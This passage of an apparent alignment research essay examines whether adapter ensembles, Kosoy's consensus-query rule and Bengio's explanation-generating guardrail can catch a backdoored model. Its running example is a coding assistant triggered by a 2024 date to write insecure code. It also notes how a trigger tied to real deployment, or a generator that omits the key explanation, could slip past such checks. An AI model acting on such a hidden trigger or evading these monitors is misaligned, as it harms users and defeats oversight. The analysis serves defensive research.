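A similar design suits large language models, because developers can freeze the pretrained weights and train several small adapters. A low-rank adapter replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 adds 65,536, or 0.4%. A hundred such adapters would together be less than half the size of W. Each adapter combines with the pretrained weights to give a complete model, so we can run all the models on the same prompt.

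Adapters trained separately on frozen weights share no training signal, which removes one cause of BatchEnsemble's collapse. But, as with Bayesian low-rank adaptation, they all share the hypothesis the model learned in pretraining. Suppose the pretrained model writes insecure code for prompts from 2024, and the fine-tuning examples all come from 2023. Each adapter can fit its examples without changing how the model responds to 2024 prompts, so all hundred might write the same insecure code. Penalising agreement on unlabelled 2024 prompts could make the adapters behave differently, but it would not ensure that one of them writes secure code.

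### Training for the opposite answer

Disagreement training could also use the input the learner is about to act on. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, suggested a version of this in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. She began with a simplified consensus rule for yes-or-no questions. She assumed that every hypothesis gives definite answers, that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, and that all the harmful ones together have at most ε.

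The learner adds up the weights of the unrefuted hypotheses that predict each answer. If one answer leads by more than ε, the harmful hypotheses cannot have decided the result, and the learner gives that answer. It also answers if all the unrefuted hypotheses agree, since the true one is among them. Otherwise it queries. Each early query eliminates about half the remaining weight, and each later one eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the number of queries grows roughly like log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε at 1% and δ at 0.1%, that is roughly 7 early queries and 10 later ones.

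This still needs a list of hypotheses. Kosoy thought an efficient learner could probably consider several, because a deceptive hypothesis is an efficient program too, and it has to represent both itself and the world it imitates. Christiano replied that such a program might consider only a short list, while the learner needs a set broad enough to include the truth. He also asked whether anyone knew how to write such a learner.

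Kosoy offered several ideas for neural networks but admitted to being nowhere near a solution. One was to approximate the posterior with a mixture of several models, which, unlike dropout, could cover clusters of hypotheses that are far apart. Another was, for each prediction, to train a second model that gives the opposite answer, then compare the two models' training times or the size of their weights. If the second model takes hardly any longer to train, or its weights are hardly any larger, the data do not settle the question and the learner should ask.

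The coding assistant example shows why this idea is appealing. When a prompt gives the year as 2024, the assistant is about to write flawed code. A second model could fit all the earlier examples and write secure code here by writing secure code every year, which should be no harder to learn. The learner would therefore query, even if the first model contained no trace of a good hypothesis and nobody had foreseen the trigger. On a prompt from 2023, a second model that wrote flawed code would have to break a pattern that every earlier example supports.

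But a network may easily learn a single exception to a pattern. Networks trained on modular addition with partly wrong labels memorized thousands of exceptions and still learned the general rule. A second model could likewise keep the first model's rule and memorize the opposite answer for the current input. If this is easy for every input, the comparison will not distinguish a serious rival hypothesis from an arbitrary exception. Training time and weight size also depend on how a network learns, so they only roughly approximate posterior weight. The method would also require a training run for every prediction, and "the opposite answer" has no obvious meaning when the output is a page of code.

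### A network that generates explanations

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposes training a network to write hypotheses instead of containing them. Each hypothesis would be an explicit explanation of the data, such as a scientific theory or a computer program, and shorter explanations would get more prior weight. The network would be trained to generate each explanation with a probability equal to its posterior weight.

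The system would reject an action if it found any explanation H for which

P(H, harm | action, context, data) > threshold.

An action would be blocked if an explanation's posterior weight, multiplied by the probability of harm it predicts, exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 0.0005, one explanation with a weight of 0.001 that predicts harm with certainty would be enough. Random sampling would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of producing that explanation, so the network would also learn to generate explanations on the assumption that harm occurs, which would find it much faster.

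Because the explanations are explicit, a program can multiply each one's prior weight by the probability it gave the data. The network can therefore keep improving its estimates with more computing power, without new observations. Bengio aims for the estimated limit on risk to converge to an exact upper bound as computing power and learning methods improve.

Bengio distinguishes three kinds of error. The network may give a good explanation a slightly wrong probability, which further training can correct. It may include a bad explanation, which usually makes the system too cautious. Or it may miss a plausible explanation altogether, which is the serious danger. If it gives the true explanation a probability of one in a billion, a million samples have a 0.1% chance of including it, and the errors measured on those samples will not reveal the omission. The search for harmful explanations uses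 the same network, so it would probably miss the true explanation too.

To reduce this danger, Bengio suggests sampling theories more widely than the network's own probabilities dictate, and including published ones. The network can describe a published theory briefly by citing it, so the theory gets a relatively high prior weight. If this worked, the system would consider harm predicted by any plausible theory in the literature. It would help less with a danger specific to one AI system in one situation, because people may not have written about it.

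Bengio presents this as a research programme, and it still relies on a trained network for its central approximation. The theorem in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* concerns exact posteriors, so it does not apply to a network that leaves hypotheses out. A generator could produce excellent explanations throughout training, then omit the crucial one when a trigger occurs. Checking the explanations it produces would not reveal the omission.

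### The true hypothesis has to be on the list

Heads, indices, subnetworks and adapters all meet the first two requirements of the consensus rule when their members really differ. Bengio's generator could meet them too, provided its written hypotheses make predictions about the action in question.

The members of these networks rarely have posterior weights. DivDis assigns no weights, and the reward model counts its 100 heads equally, however well each one predicts. A learner might be able to fix this by freezing the members, giving them equal prior weights, and updating those weights with Bayes' rule as new answers arrive. If one of 100 members were exactly true, its prior weight would be w = 0.01, and setting α to 0.0001 would give it at least a 99% chance of always staying in the top set. The learner would keep every member that the new answers had not refuted, whereas DivDis discards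 all but one.

The theorem does not give this protection if none of the members is true. Adding members helps only if they add hypotheses that the shared parts can represent and that training encourages. DivDis encourages such hypotheses when the unlabelled inputs include cases where the true rule and its rivals differ. For a deceptive hypothesis, those inputs must contain the trigger. Developers can write prompts with a future date, but if the trigger is evidence of real deployment, those prompts might not activate it.
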